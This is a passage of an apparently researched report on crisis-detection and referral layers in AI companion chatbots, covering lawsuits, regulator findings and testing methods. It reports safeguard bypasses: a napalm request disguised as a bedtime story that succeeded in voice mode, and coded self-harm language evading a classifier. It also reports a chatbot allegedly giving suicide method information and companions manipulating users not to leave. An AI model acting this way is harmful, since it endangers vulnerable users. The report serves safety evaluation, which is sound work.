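A scripted reply is the most predictable option, and Replika used to choose one from a curated set. But a script can sound as if the companion has suddenly left, just when the user has confided in it. A specially trained model can respond to what the person said, but is more likely to make a mistake. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported in September that OpenAI had begun sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying.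 OpenAI said these models applied its safety guidelines more consistently.

A companion operator also has to decide whether the character should stay in role when referring a user to help. The user may be more willing to listen to a familiar voice, but could mistake a hotline recommendation from a vampire prince for part of the scene. The interface should therefore show the referral in plain language, separate from the character's speech.

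A referral can also fail for practical reasons. The 988 Lifeline takes calls and texts in the US, but a user in Lebanon or Australia needs a different number. An app that infers the country from the user's language alone may show the wrong one. The notice should let the user call or text with one tap, since copying a number is an extra step in a crisis. It should also offer text or online chat, where available, because a teenager in a shared bedroom may not be able to speak aloud.

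Operators have to choose how often to repeat the notice. A user can dismiss a notice that appears only once and never see it again, but may stop noticing one that appears after every sad sentence. A reasonable rule would be to show the full notice when the system first detects risk and whenever the risk appears to rise, and to keep a small help button on the screen at other times.

### Referring immediately or talking first

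One argument for referring users immediately is that a false alarm only shows a phone number to someone who isn't at risk, whereas with a delay, someone who is at risk could close the app after one message and never see the referral. The companion also isn't a clinician, and every further reply gives it another chance to say something harmful. In the example above, referring all 11,335 flagged users would be easy to justify even though most of the referrals would be false alarms.

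Crisis lines appear to help people who reach them. *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes* (Gould, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) found that suicidal callers' intent to die, hopelessness and psychological pain fell during the call. The study had no comparison group, so some callers might have felt better anyway. It also covered only people who had already decided to ring.

Many people who see a referral to a crisis service don't go on to use the service. In a 2019 trial, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock studied users of Koko, a peer-support app, whose posts a classifier had identified as signs of a crisis. Only about 22% said they were very likely to use the crisis services the app suggested. Those who didn't use them often said they just wanted to chat or felt their thoughts were too intense.

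One trial gave a randomly chosen group of users a short automated exchange that addressed whatever was putting them off using crisis services. Among users who answered a follow-up several hours later, use of crisis services was 23% higher in this group. Fewer than half of users answered, and they reported their own behaviour, so the true effect could be quite different. Still, the words around a phone number may affect whether anyone uses it.

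The best argument for keeping the conversation going comes from Ateev Mehrotra, a doctor who co-wrote the chatbot study. In the Fortune article, he criticised chatbots for mostly just telling people to call a hotline. Doctors can intervene when a patient is at high risk and, in some cases, hold the patient against their will. A companion can't do that and shouldn't try to provide treatment, but it can acknowledge what the user said, ask whether they are in immediate danger, and ask what would make it hard to call a hotline.

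The interface can show the number immediately while the companion asks its question, so none of this has to delay the referral. If the user says they don't want to talk to a stranger, the companion can suggest the text service or help them write a message to their sister. The operator should limit this exchange to a few tested responses, since an open-ended conversation carries the same risks as a long role-play.

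Deciding whether to end the conversation is harder. Ending it prevents further harmful replies and makes clear that the companion isn't a substitute for help. But it could also leave a person alone at the worst time and teach them not to be honest in the next chat. None of the state laws that Wrigley and Hanson discuss sets a threshold for ending a conversation.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) analyses a California bill on temporary "crisis interruption pauses" for companion chatbots, and warns that chatbots which adapt to users and flatter them can draw vulnerable people into a loop that reinforces harmful beliefs. A pause would interrupt that loop, and is probably the right response when a companion keeps encouraging a user to despair. But it could harm a user who is calming down and about to ring a friend, so an operator should pause the role-play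 and keep a restricted support mode open.

### Escalating to another person

Human reviewers can read the surrounding messages and recognise a song lyric or a story. They need training and access to intimate conversations, and there must be enough of them to cover nights. If a review takes ten minutes, the 11,335 weekly flags in the example would take about 1,890 hours, which is full-time work for 47 people for every million users. Reviewing the flags from the detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would take about ten people.

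Reviewers make mistakes too. If they passed on 80% of the true cases and 2% of the false ones, they would escalate 1,080 people at risk and about 200 others, which raises precision to 84%. They would also drop 270 true cases, in addition to the 150 the detector missed. An operator could accept dropping those 270 at review only if it had already shown every flagged user a referral.

Parents can act faster than a remote reviewer, and they can stay with a child, remove dangerous items and arrange care. But an alert to parents can also expose a child to punishment or violence, or reveal something the child had told only the companion, such as their sexuality. The alert should therefore describe the danger and how to respond, and leave out the transcript. Reviewers also need a way to choose another contact when the chats suggest that a parent is causing the danger.

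The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, are suing OpenAI over his death. They allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life at about 2:10 a.m. on 30 March 2026, and that OpenAI alerted neither them nor the authorities before he died 23 days later, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). His mother says she was asleep in the same house. ChatGPT's notifications to parents depend on linked accounts, so they can't reach every family. To alert parents more reliably, a service has to ask for a contact at sign-up, before a crisis.

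Adults can choose who is alerted if they seem at risk. In September 2025, OpenAI was planning to let ChatGPT users add trusted contacts. Letting users choose respects their wishes better than alerting a relative the company has picked, but isolated people may have nobody to name.

Calling emergency services may be justified when someone has described an attempt in progress. But the operator may have only an email address and an approximate location, which isn't enough for a dispatcher to send help. Police visits can also frighten people and occasionally turn violent. If an operator called the police about every flagged user in the example, it would send them to nearly 10,000 people by mistake. People who learned of this would probably disclose less, which would make detection worse for everyone.

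Whether an AI company has a legal duty to alert anyone is still in dispute. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*, reports that OpenAI argued in federal court against applying the standard that requires psychotherapists to warn authorities of a patient's credible violent threats. That case concerns violence against others. A therapist has met the patient and can judge their manner, which gives OpenAI's argument some support. But a companion operator may hold thousands of messages from the same person, more than most therapists ever hear, so this difference doesn't settle what the operator should do with those messages.

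### Recording what happened

A useful record contains the time, the detector's score, the threshold in use, the system's response and whether the user tapped the referral. With this information, staff can tell whether the system missed a warning or detected it and did nothing. They don't need to keep the whole conversation for every flag, and they should restrict access to whatever they keep.

Many state laws require operators to report how many referrals they make, but these counts are easy to misread. A rise from 1,000 to 2,000 could mean that more users were at risk, that the operator lowered its threshold, or that the same people saw the notice twice. Wrigley and Hanson point out that the reports will also be inaccurate if models keep missing passive statements, because missed users aren't counted.

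Clinicians would have to read many conversations to measure how many at-risk users the system misses. In the example, 150 of the 988,665 unflagged users are at risk, so clinicians who read the conversations of 10,000 unflagged users chosen at random should expect to find only one or two who are at risk. An operator can learn more by sampling users who scored just below the threshold, but that sample gives no information about users who scored close to zero. An operator reporting recall honestly would give a range and explain how it made the estimate.

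### Flagging without acting in the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. ChatGPT wasn't designed as a companion chatbot, but the *First Amended Complaint* alleges that Adam came to treat it as his closest confidant. His parents also claim that OpenAI's systems detected the danger and failed to act on it.

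According to the complaint, those systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm, with 181 scoring above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, and ChatGPT's memory recorded that Adam was 16. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT could refuse requests for copyrighted text.

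If those figures are right, the choice of threshold can't explain why the operator didn't act. A rule that responded only to scores above 90% would still have triggered 23 times. A rule that sent an account to a reviewer after ten flags in a week would have triggered before he died, even if every score had been moderate.

Adam's last photograph, which showed preparations for a suicide attempt, allegedly received a self-harm score of 0%. According to OpenAI documentation quoted in the complaint, the company's detection tool is up to 99.8% accurate. But if 0.05% of messages contain signs of risk, a tool that never flagged anything would be 99.95% accurate.

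The parents blame OpenAI's instructions for the lack of action. They allege that in May 2024 the company replaced a rule requiring ChatGPT to refuse discussions of self-harm with an instruction to give users space to feel heard and not to change or quit the conversation. The model was also supposed to avoid encouraging self-harm. Staying in the conversation can be good practice, as the Koko trial suggests, but it becomes dangerous if the replies aren't safe. The parents allege in their complaint that ChatGPT gave Adam information about methods and urged him not to leave a sign that might have led his family to stop him.

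The complaint also argues that OpenAI tested the wrong kind of use. By its account, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 shows that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests and 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The two sets of tests may also have differed in difficulty, so conversation length may not explain the whole gap, but the lower score describes the kind of use at issue much better.

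OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its court filing, the company said he had shown significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used ChatGPT (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). Its lawyers said the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. They added that he had told ChatGPT people ignored his repeated cries for help (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use and disguised his intentions to get around the safeguards (The Decoder, *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*).

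Both sides' numbers could be correct, because a system can flag 377 messages, offer help more than 100 times and never escalate. If a user has seen the referral dozens of times and says that asking people for help hasn't worked, showing it again is unlikely to achieve much. By then, a protocol should have brought in a human reviewer or, for a 16-year-old, alerted a parent. Neither step would necessarily have saved him, and causation is one of the main points the two sides dispute.

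No court had decided that question when the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped the Raine case with others as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, after a hearing on 30 January 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists 12 cases. More families, including the Habibs, have since sued, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) described OpenAI's legal responsibility as still unsettled on 1 December.

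## Which layers companion companies say they use

Much of the available detail about companion apps' safety measures comes from Australia's eSafety Commissioner. On 16 October 2025, the regulator sent legal notices to Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi. It asked how each had protected children from pornography, self-harm material and child sexual abuse material between 1 July and 30 September. In Australia, child sexual abuse material includes text and AI-generated images. The regulator published a summary of the answers on 24 March 2026, according to MLex's *AI chatbots fail to protect children from online harm, Australian regulator says* (2026).

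### How far to trust the answers

eSafety can enforce these notices with civil penalties, so the companies had more reason to answer accurately than they would in a blog post. However, eSafety didn't test the answers, and its summary makes no judgement about how well the companies' tools worked.

This makes a company's admission that it lacks a safety measure more reliable than its claim to have one. A company that says it has no output filter probably doesn't have one, because it gains nothing by lying about that. If it says it has one, the filter could catch nearly everything or very little.

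In its press statement, eSafety said popular companion chatbots were failing to protect Australian children from sexually explicit content. The companies' answers show large gaps in their safeguards, but they don't measure how often children saw such content. In the regulator's separate survey, 4% of 13- to 17-year-olds who had used an assistant or a companion said it had messaged them about kissing or sex. Most children who had used either had never used a companion, so this figure is weak evidence about the four apps.

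### The four companies layer by layer

The table shows what the companies reported for those three months. Except in the first row, percentages are shares of all the models a company used. "New" abuse material is material not yet in a database of confirmed images. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system produce prohibited content.

| Layer | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
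| Checks on initial training data, as a share of the company's own models | 79%; another 11% used data that others had screened; 11% out of scope | 75%; 25% out of scope | No models of its own | No pre-training of its own |
| Fine-tuning on users' conversations | Yes, with checks for all three harms | Yes, with checks for harmful content | No | Yes, with a classifier for child sexual abuse and self-harm |
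| Age assurance | Store rating, declared age or both | Store rating, declared age or both | Store rating, declared age or both | Store rating, declared age or both |
| Input filters: new child sexual abuse material | All models | 33%; none on 22%; partner hosts 11%; 33% out of scope | 56%, blocklist only | 67% |
| Input filters: self-harm and pornography | All models | Same as above | None | 50% |
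| Output filters: new child sexual abuse material | 89%; 11% out of scope | 22%; none on 11%; 67% out of scope | None | 50% |
| Output filters: self-harm | 89%; 11% out of scope | 22%; none on 11%; 67% out of scope | None | 83% or 17% (eSafety gives both) |
| Output filters: pornography | 89%; 11% out of scope | 22%; none on 11%; 67% out of scope | None | 67% or 33% (eSafety gives both) |
| Referral when a user's message mentions self-harm | Yes | No, according to eSafety | No | No |
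| Red-teaming | All models in use | All models in use | Some models | Some models |
| Safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |

All four companies did some red-teaming and filtered users' messages, though Chub AI filtered only for child sexual abuse material. None had what eSafety considered robust age assurance. Chai took no action against users it found to be under its minimum age, whereas the other three permanently banned or suspended them.

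Character.AI was the only company that filtered the replies of every relevant model, and the only one that eSafety credited with referring users to help. It was also the only one that reported telling users how long they had been on the service, though only if they were under 18. Chai, Chub AI and Nomi reported no robust measures for reminding users that they were talking to an AI.

### What a share of models means

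The share of models a company filters can be very different from the share of conversations it filters. If one of a company's ten models writes 90% of the replies and the company filters only the other nine, it covers 90% of its models but 10% of its replies. This could matter at Nomi, where the models without input checks for self-harm or pornography included the one it had developed itself. eSafety doesn't report how many conversations each model handled.

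The totals also include models that don't need a particular filter, such as those that only turn text into speech or check the work of the main models. eSafety counts these as out of scope. Chai's output filters covered 22% of its models, but two-thirds were out of scope. Chai filtered two of the three remaining text, image and video models. The third was the model hosted by an outside partner, which didn't check replies.

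The 22% of Chai's models without input filters may be speech models, because eSafety seems to have included audio models when looking at inputs but not outputs. That would explain why eSafety criticises Chai in its key findings only for leaving outputs unchecked.

The percentages in the training-data row cover only the models each company built itself, not those trained by other organisations. Character.AI had built about a third of its models and reported checking the initial data for 79% of those, or roughly 26% of all the models it used. The same calculation gives about 33% for Chai.

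eSafety contradicts itself on Nomi's output filters. The text of its report puts the share of models without a self-harm check at 17%, but the figures in its chart put it at 83%. For pornography, the text gives 33% and the chart 67%. They agree only on new child sexual abuse material, at 50%. Someone may have swapped the covered and uncovered shares in one of the two places, since a swap makes no difference at 50%.

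All of Nomi's percentages are consistent with a total of six models, so either one or five of them may have lacked a self-harm check. Nomi generally prefers to rely on the trained model, which fits five better, but this is weak evidence, so the two figures are best quoted together.

### How each company handled self-harm

#### Character.AI

Character.AI ran classifiers on users' messages and the models' replies. The adult version also had blocklists for messages. However, its crisis referral for adults depended on a list of terms. An adult who wrote "Everyone would be better off without me" might have triggered the self-harm classifier but seen no hotline number, because those words weren't on the list.

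The under-18 version had a second trigger for referrals, a classifier that ran on the companion's replies. It could prompt a referral even when the user's words matched nothing on the list. Character.AI has since ended open-ended chat for minors, and eSafety doesn't record whether the company moved this trigger to the adult version. Doing so would be an obvious improvement, since Character.AI already had the classifier.

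#### Chai

Chai told eSafety that when its intent classifier flagged a message, a substitute model replied and provided "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". But eSafety lists Chai among the companies that didn't direct users to help when they detected self-harm.

Timing may explain this. Chai also said it was "rolling out" a system to refuse and redirect messages about self-harm and child sexual abuse, and eSafety lists real-time redirection among the changes companies made or planned after the notices. Alternatively, eSafety may not have counted the substitute model's words as a referral, since a model can encourage someone to seek support without giving a phone number.

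#### Nomi

Nomi relied most on the companion itself to recognise distress. Its founder, Alex Cardinell, had defended a similar approach in an interview that Crisis Now describes. He said a companion talking to a user at risk should stay in character and avoid "corporate-speak", and that it would decide what would help the user most. His interviewer, the journalist Casey Newton, objected that the company should clearly intervene in such a case.

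Cardinell has a point about tone, but it doesn't follow that the companion should also decide whether the user sees a hotline number.

#### Chub AI

Chub AI had no tool for detecting self-harm in users' messages or in its models' replies, and its terms of service didn't specifically prohibit encouraging suicide. To control replies, it relied on choosing models it believed were less likely to produce adult content, and it had no mechanism to check their output.

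Companies are sensible to choose a cautious model, but they also need to test it. Chub AI used only models that members of an open platform had fine-tuned and shared, and it had fine-tuned 56% of them further. Zhao, Hu and colleagues found that fine-tuning for role-play can make a model much less likely to refuse harmful requests. Chub AI red-teamed some of its models, but it told eSafety that it made no changes as a result during those three months.

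### What the companies did after finding a problem

Chub AI had the fewest filters, but it reported the strictest response to abuse images in users' messages. It said it removed the images, reported them to an enforcement authority, warned the user that the behaviour was criminal and deleted the account. Nomi suspended users for seven days if they repeatedly asked for child sexual abuse material, a response eSafety considered inadequate.

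Character.AI reported known abuse material in users' messages to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but didn't report new material. It banned or suspended users when it found new material in the model's replies, but not when the material was only in the users' messages. Neither Chai nor Nomi said that it reported such material to the authorities.

The companies also gave eSafety the number of user reports that they had confirmed as breaches of their terms.

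| Subject of confirmed reports | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 3,164 | 504 | Not in its terms | 0 |
| Child sexual exploitation and abuse | 1,527 | 8 | 47 | 2 |
| Self-harm | 642 | 28 | Not in its terms | 2 |

These figures can't show which service is safest. Character.AI was the largest of the four companies, and its service was the most popular among Australian children. A user who enjoys a sexual conversation is unlikely to report it. All 47 of Chub AI's reports concerned drawings and came from "trusted flaggers", people or organisations with particular expertise in harmful material. Chub AI has no self-harm figure because its terms didn't mention self-harm, so a low count can mean that a company has few rules.

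Character.AI's 37 safety staff consisted of 16 moderators (11 of them contractors), five engineers who spent at least half their time on safety, and 16 others. The company confirmed 5,333 reports, or about 58 a day, which is fewer than four a day per moderator. The 16 moderators could probably handle that many, even with the reports the company rejected. Reviewing everyone a suicide-risk classifier flags is a much larger job, which took 47 full-time reviewers per million users in the earlier hypothetical example.

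Chai's total of 6.5 includes engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on safety. Nomi had seven employees in total and said they spent time on safety but none specialised in it. A company of that size can run automatic filters and show a hotline number, but it can't have someone available at all hours to read urgent cases.

Red-teaming led to changes at three of the companies. Character.AI and Chai retrained their classifiers. Nomi adjusted its system prompts and held back models that failed its self-harm checks. It also said thousands of beta testers had tested its own model for child sexual abuse and self-harm content. That many testers can reveal a wide range of failures, but people who volunteer to try a new companion may not be the best judges of how it should reply to someone at risk.

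### What changed after September 2025

Chub AI blocked access from Australia on 1 October 2025. eSafety describes this as the company's decision, made while the regulator was discussing its safety expectations with providers, but the block began 15 days before the formal notice. Before the block, Australians who searched for some companions saw a message that local law restricted the content, followed by "Please use a VPN" (software that hides a user's location). A location-based block does little to stop anyone who uses a VPN, and it doesn't affect users in other countries.

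Chai told eSafety that from 8 March 2026 it no longer offered free access in Australia. People there can still download the app but need a paid subscription to chat. This probably keeps out many children who can't pay, but a payment doesn't prove that the user is an adult. Chai's *Safety Center* nevertheless lists paid subscriptions among its age-assurance measures, alongside selfie-based age estimates and identity checks through Persona.

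Nomi's main addition was its hidden instruction, in the "Boundaries" section of each companion's settings, against child sexual abuse content and encouragement of self-harm. eSafety also lists better detection of both harms among the improvements Nomi had made or planned. A separate detector would be more valuable than the instruction.

Character.AI introduced age assurance for Australian users in early 2026. Fortune reported that the company had attributed its decision to end open-ended chat for minors partly to regulators' questions. The company plans to add sentiment analysis meant to detect negative emotional cues and intervene in a crisis. If it works, it could reach adults whose words don't match the term list.

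### What companies publish about their crisis protocols

Companies have also started publishing crisis protocols because *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* requires operators to post details of their protocols on their websites. These pages help readers compare what companies say happens after detection, but they contain much less information about how well detection works.

Chai says that it scans every user message for self-harm content in real time. If it finds any, the system refuses to answer or substitutes a safer reply. When a user expresses an intention to self-harm, Chai shows a notification referring them to crisis services. This would close the gap in referrals that eSafety identified. However, Chai's protocol describes scanning only users' messages, so it is unclear whether anyone now checks replies from models run by a partner.

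Chai also says on its page that its models and safety systems are designed to refuse sexually explicit content, but it offers users an optional filter to "hide explicit messages". It is unclear how these measures fit together, because the filter would have little to hide if the models and safety systems reliably refused such content.

Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025) covers its chatbot, Pi, and cites the California law. When the company detects self-harm or suicidal content, Pi acknowledges the user's distress and directs them to local services through ThroughLine's directory of helplines. Pi also interrupts conversations that could encourage self-harm and may pause them. Inflection AI says it gives the model examples of good replies in a crisis and tests the model on its own safety benchmarks. It doesn't publish the results or explain how it detects risk.

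Anthropic has published a similar protocol for Claude, its general assistant. Claude is trained in how to respond to distress, while a detection system displays a banner with crisis services. Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* explains that this system is separate from Claude. The user can therefore still see a hotline number if the chat model fails to respond properly, which is a clear advantage over Nomi's approach.

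The banner can also appear when a user asks how to help someone else or discusses fiction centred on suicide. This will produce more unnecessary banners, but a banner interrupts a story much less than a refusal does. Companion operators could use the same method for role-play.

None of these three protocols gives its detector's recall, false positive rate or threshold. A company whose detector caught 30% of users at risk could publish the same description as one whose detector caught 95%. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) find a similar problem among general-purpose chatbots, whose methods of detection and response they describe as varied and often opaque. They say that AI companies develop these methods largely in isolation because of legal sensitivity and competition. Error rates would be a good first thing to share,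 since a company can publish them without revealing its term list or model.

### Replika's detailed older account

Replika has described its layers in more detail than most companies, but mostly in its old, undated post. Replika says it used classifiers and paid crowdworkers to find harmful training data. It then fine-tuned the model on several hundred sample answers, annotated by its own team, which taught the model to object to things like violence and discrimination. Replika found that this worked reasonably well "in short contexts", a significant limitation for a product built around long relationships.

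Replika's classifier sorted the model's replies as well as users' messages. The prepared responses to self-harm included hotline information and questions about what had caused the feelings and whether the person was in a safe place. Replika also had a "Get Help" button above the message box, with nine options such as "I am in crisis" and "I can't sleep". The crisis option showed a US hotline number and directed people outside the US to an international list. The other options started scripts written with cognitive behavioural therapists.

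The button is a good idea because it works even when detection fails, if the user is willing to press it. Replika also asked users for their birthday again or temporarily suspended their access if they mentioned being underage.

In its current help page, which is much shorter, Replika tells users who are in immediate danger or in crisis to leave the app and call emergency services, and suggests hotlines. This advice is sound for someone who looks for the page, but the page doesn't describe what the companion does when a user mentions suicide in a chat. The older post is undated, so readers can't tell from it which of the safeguards it describes still exist.

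### Character rules and the smallest operators

Platforms that let users write characters also publish rules for those users. JanitorAI's *Suicide And Self-harm* allows characters with suicidal thoughts or a history of suicide attempts in serious stories, but bans methods, encouragement and any image of a suicide attempt. It also bans jokes and coded language that encourage self-harm, whatever the writer intended. JanitorAI links to a separate protocol for California.

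Such rules help moderators decide which characters to remove, but someone still has to find those characters. Shortly after Character.AI announced stronger safeguards in 2024, Futurism found dozens of suicide-themed characters still on the platform.

Some very small operators publish protocols too. flrt ai's *Safety & Crisis Support* describes layered classifiers and says the approach is designed to align with SB 243. MatchWell's *Safety Protocols* (2025) covers "digital twins", which the company classes as companion chatbots. According to the document, the system blocks replies and shows US crisis lines when it detects self-harm signals.

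Daydream Center describes its safety measures more specifically than the larger companies do. When it detects a possible crisis, the companion stops replying and a full-screen panel shows services for the user's region. The system doesn't treat closing the panel as a sign that the user is safe, and it assesses the next message afresh. A filter also checks every reply before the user sees it, and "fails closed", meaning that a technical fault in the filter blocks the reply. These are sensible choices, but this is the company's own description, and the product may not work as well as the protocol suggests.

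The protocols differ most on whether the chatbot should keep talking. Daydream Center and MatchWell stop the companion's replies, Chai refuses or substitutes a reply, and Pi responds but may pause the chat. Claude is supposed to remain supportive. Stopping risks abandoning the user, but it is understandable for a small company that has no clinicians and can't be confident in its model's replies.

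### What smaller operators leave to suppliers

Most of the models these companies use came from other developers. Nomi told eSafety that 67% of its models were unmodified commercial models, 17% were community models and 17% were its own. Chai had built 44% of its models and Character.AI 33%, while Chub AI had built none. Smaller operators therefore leave suppliers to do most or all of the screening of pre-training data and much of the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

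They also buy other layers from outside suppliers. Chub AI used a detector from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, to look for known abuse images on some of its models. Chai and Character.AI use Persona for age checks, and Inflection AI and Anthropic use ThroughLine for crisis line referrals. This is usually sensible, because a seven-person company is unlikely to maintain a better list of the world's crisis lines than a specialist.

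An operator that buys a safety layer from another company still has decisions to make. ThroughLine can supply the right hotline number, but the app has to detect when to show it. An operator that rents a model should ask whether the supplier filters users' messages, the model's replies or both, and filter whatever the supplier doesn't.

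## Testing whether the layers work together

A companion chatbot can have every safety layer its company describes and still fail to protect a user. A classifier may flag a message without triggering a referral, or a filter may check typed chats but not voice chats. To find these failures, someone has to test the finished product with all its layers running.

### Setting up the test

A tester should start by listing the harms to test and the layers that ought to prevent each one. The table gives four examples.

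| Harm | Layer that should act first | Backup | What an outside tester can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user plans suicide and gets no help | Crisis detector and referral | The model's own reply | Any hotline notice, and the companion's reply |
| A 14-year-old gets sexual role-play | Age assurance | Output filter | Whether the account can chat, and whether the app blocks replies |
| The companion praises a user for skipping meals | Fine-tuning | Output filter | The reply |
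| The companion pressures a user not to leave | Fine-tuning | Often none | The reply, and any later notifications |

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) describes emotionally loaded messages that companion apps send just as a user says goodbye. A filter for self-harm or sexual content isn't designed to stop these messages, so the test should include attempts to end the conversation.

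The tester then creates accounts with different declared ages, such as 14, 17 and 30. On another account, the tester should declare an adult age and later mention being 14, to check whether the app reacts. An app may also treat a new account differently from an established one, so *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* gave each account a history of ordinary talk about childhood, work and hobbies before testing anything risky.

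The tester needs several scripts for each harm. In an explicit script for suicide risk, the user states a plan. In an indirect one, the user asks who would look after the dog. In a slow one, small signs appear over 20 or more messages. The tester should also include harmless scripts that look similar, such as a user writing a funeral scene, because otherwise an app that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

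A chatbot can reply differently each time it is given the same script, so testers have to repeat every script. If a script produces a harmful reply in one run out of ten, a single run will miss it 90% of the time, ten runs will miss it 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and 30 runs will miss it 4% of the time. Testing four harms with three scripts each, at three user ages and with ten repeats, already takes 360 conversations.

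Researchers usually have a language model play the user in tests of this size. Simulated users can be unrealistically agreeable or drift from their assigned persona. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation*, a second model scored each message for consistency with the persona and scenario before it went to the app, and asked for up to two rewrites. *SimAI* (2026) builds each simulated user from a network of thoughts, emotions and behaviours, and different parts become active as the conversation develops. Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed its simulated patients and rated them more authentic than those from other methods.

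Finally, the tester records which layer acted and at which message. An outside tester can see only what appears on the screen, such as a warning that the app has removed a reply, a hotline panel or a sudden change in the companion's tone. Testers should save screenshots as well as text, because a transcript may leave out a notice that appeared outside the chat. If nothing appears, an outsider can't tell whether the detector missed the message or flagged it without any effect. The operator can check its logs, and can also rerun the scripts on a private copy with one layer switched off at a time to see how much each contributes.

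### The arithmetic of stacked layers

Suppose a term list, a classifier and the chat model each miss 10% of users at risk, and any one of them can trigger a referral. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss the same user is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If three layers each miss 10% of users at risk, and their misses are independent, one out of 1,000 users at risk would get no referral. But if all three miss the same people, 100 would get no referral, the same number as with one layer.

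Real systems fall somewhere in between, and a few difficult cases can push them a long way towards the higher figure. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 users state their risk explicitly and 100 only hint at it. Each layer misses 2% of the explicit users and 82% of the others, which is 18 + 82 = 100 people, or 10% as before. Even if the layers' errors are independent within each group, the results are very different:

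- All three layers miss almost none of the explicit users (900 × 0.02³ = 0.007).
- All three miss 55 of the users who only hint (100 × 0.82³).

The system therefore misses about 55 users rather than one. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would only reduce this number to 45. A layer that worked differently, perhaps by comparing messages across several days, and caught half of those 55 would reduce it to about 28.

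False alarms also add up. If three layers each wrongly flag 1% of harmless messages, and a single flag is enough to trigger a notice, up to 3% of those messages will trigger one.

Extra layers don't help when every step has to succeed. If a detector catches 90% of users at risk, the app displays a notice to 95% of those, and the phone number in the notice works in the user's country 95% of the time, only about 81% of users at risk get a number they can use. An operator that tests only its detector would report 90% and miss the later failures.

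### Why the layers miss the same people

A term list, a classifier and the chat model may all miss an indirect sign of risk, such as "Who would look after my dog?", because all three rely on the same weak evidence. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, who invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and how close they were to doing it. When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's safety classifier didn't trigger.

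Better responses to explicit statements of suicidal intent can hide this weakness. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 review, reports that newer general chatbots respond much better when simulated teenagers say directly that they want to die. But Common Sense Media (2025), a US consumer advocacy group, found that general chatbots missed "breadcrumbs", or signs of a crisis scattered through a conversation. Handling explicit statements better lowers every layer's average miss rate but barely changes the number of cases that the layers miss together.

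Long role-play has a similar effect because it gives every layer the same reason to treat a worrying message as harmless. After two hours of a tragic romance, a despairing message looks like the next line of the story. Giving the filter the whole conversation may not help, because most of it is fiction.

Training can also leave a model and its filter weak on the same harms. Liao and colleagues tested ten models and found that even the five safest failed more often in conversations about harms within the relationship, such as control, manipulation and infidelity (9.5%), than in those about other harms (6.4%). General-purpose filters were also very poor at detecting relationship harms, so they would be a weak backup where the models fail more often. Operators need to know how often a model and a filter fail on the same conversation, which the study didn't measure.

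### What outside tests have found

Concern about how companion chatbots respond to people in crisis predates most of today's safeguards. In *Chatbots and Mental Health* (2024), De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues studied real conversations on two companion apps and tested several others. They found mental-health crises in a "non-negligible minority" of users' conversations, and the apps often failed to recognise distress or respond appropriately. The researchers tested only the apps' replies, not the layers behind them, and the products have changed so much that the results are now mainly of historical interest.

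Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* of Character.AI, dated 10 April 2025, is a rare test that points to a particular layer. Testers worked with experts from Stanford's Brainstorm Lab and used accounts modelled on adults and on users aged 14 and 17. When a tester asked for instructions for making napalm, disguised as a grandmother's bedtime story, Character.AI's filter blocked the reply. The tester then switched to voice mode, and the companion gave the instructions.

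The text filter had worked, but voice mode provided a way around it. The app saved written transcripts of voice chats, which a filter could have checked. Some testers found that voice mode seemed to remove all the protections on teenagers' accounts.

Obvious statements about self-harm usually produced a hotline number or another suitable response, while subtler approaches got past the safeguards. The assessment doesn't give a failure rate, so it shows that these failures could happen but not how often they did. Character.AI has since ended open-ended chat for minors, which removes this risk to teenagers wherever its age checks work. The assessment can't show whether voice mode still has weaker filters for adults.

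Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025), published later that month, summarises tests of Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other companions. Testers easily got past the age gates, and the group rated companions an "unacceptable" risk for minors. Better filters alone might not change that rating, because the group also objects to the emotional attachment that companions are designed to create.

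#### Companions compared with general chatbots

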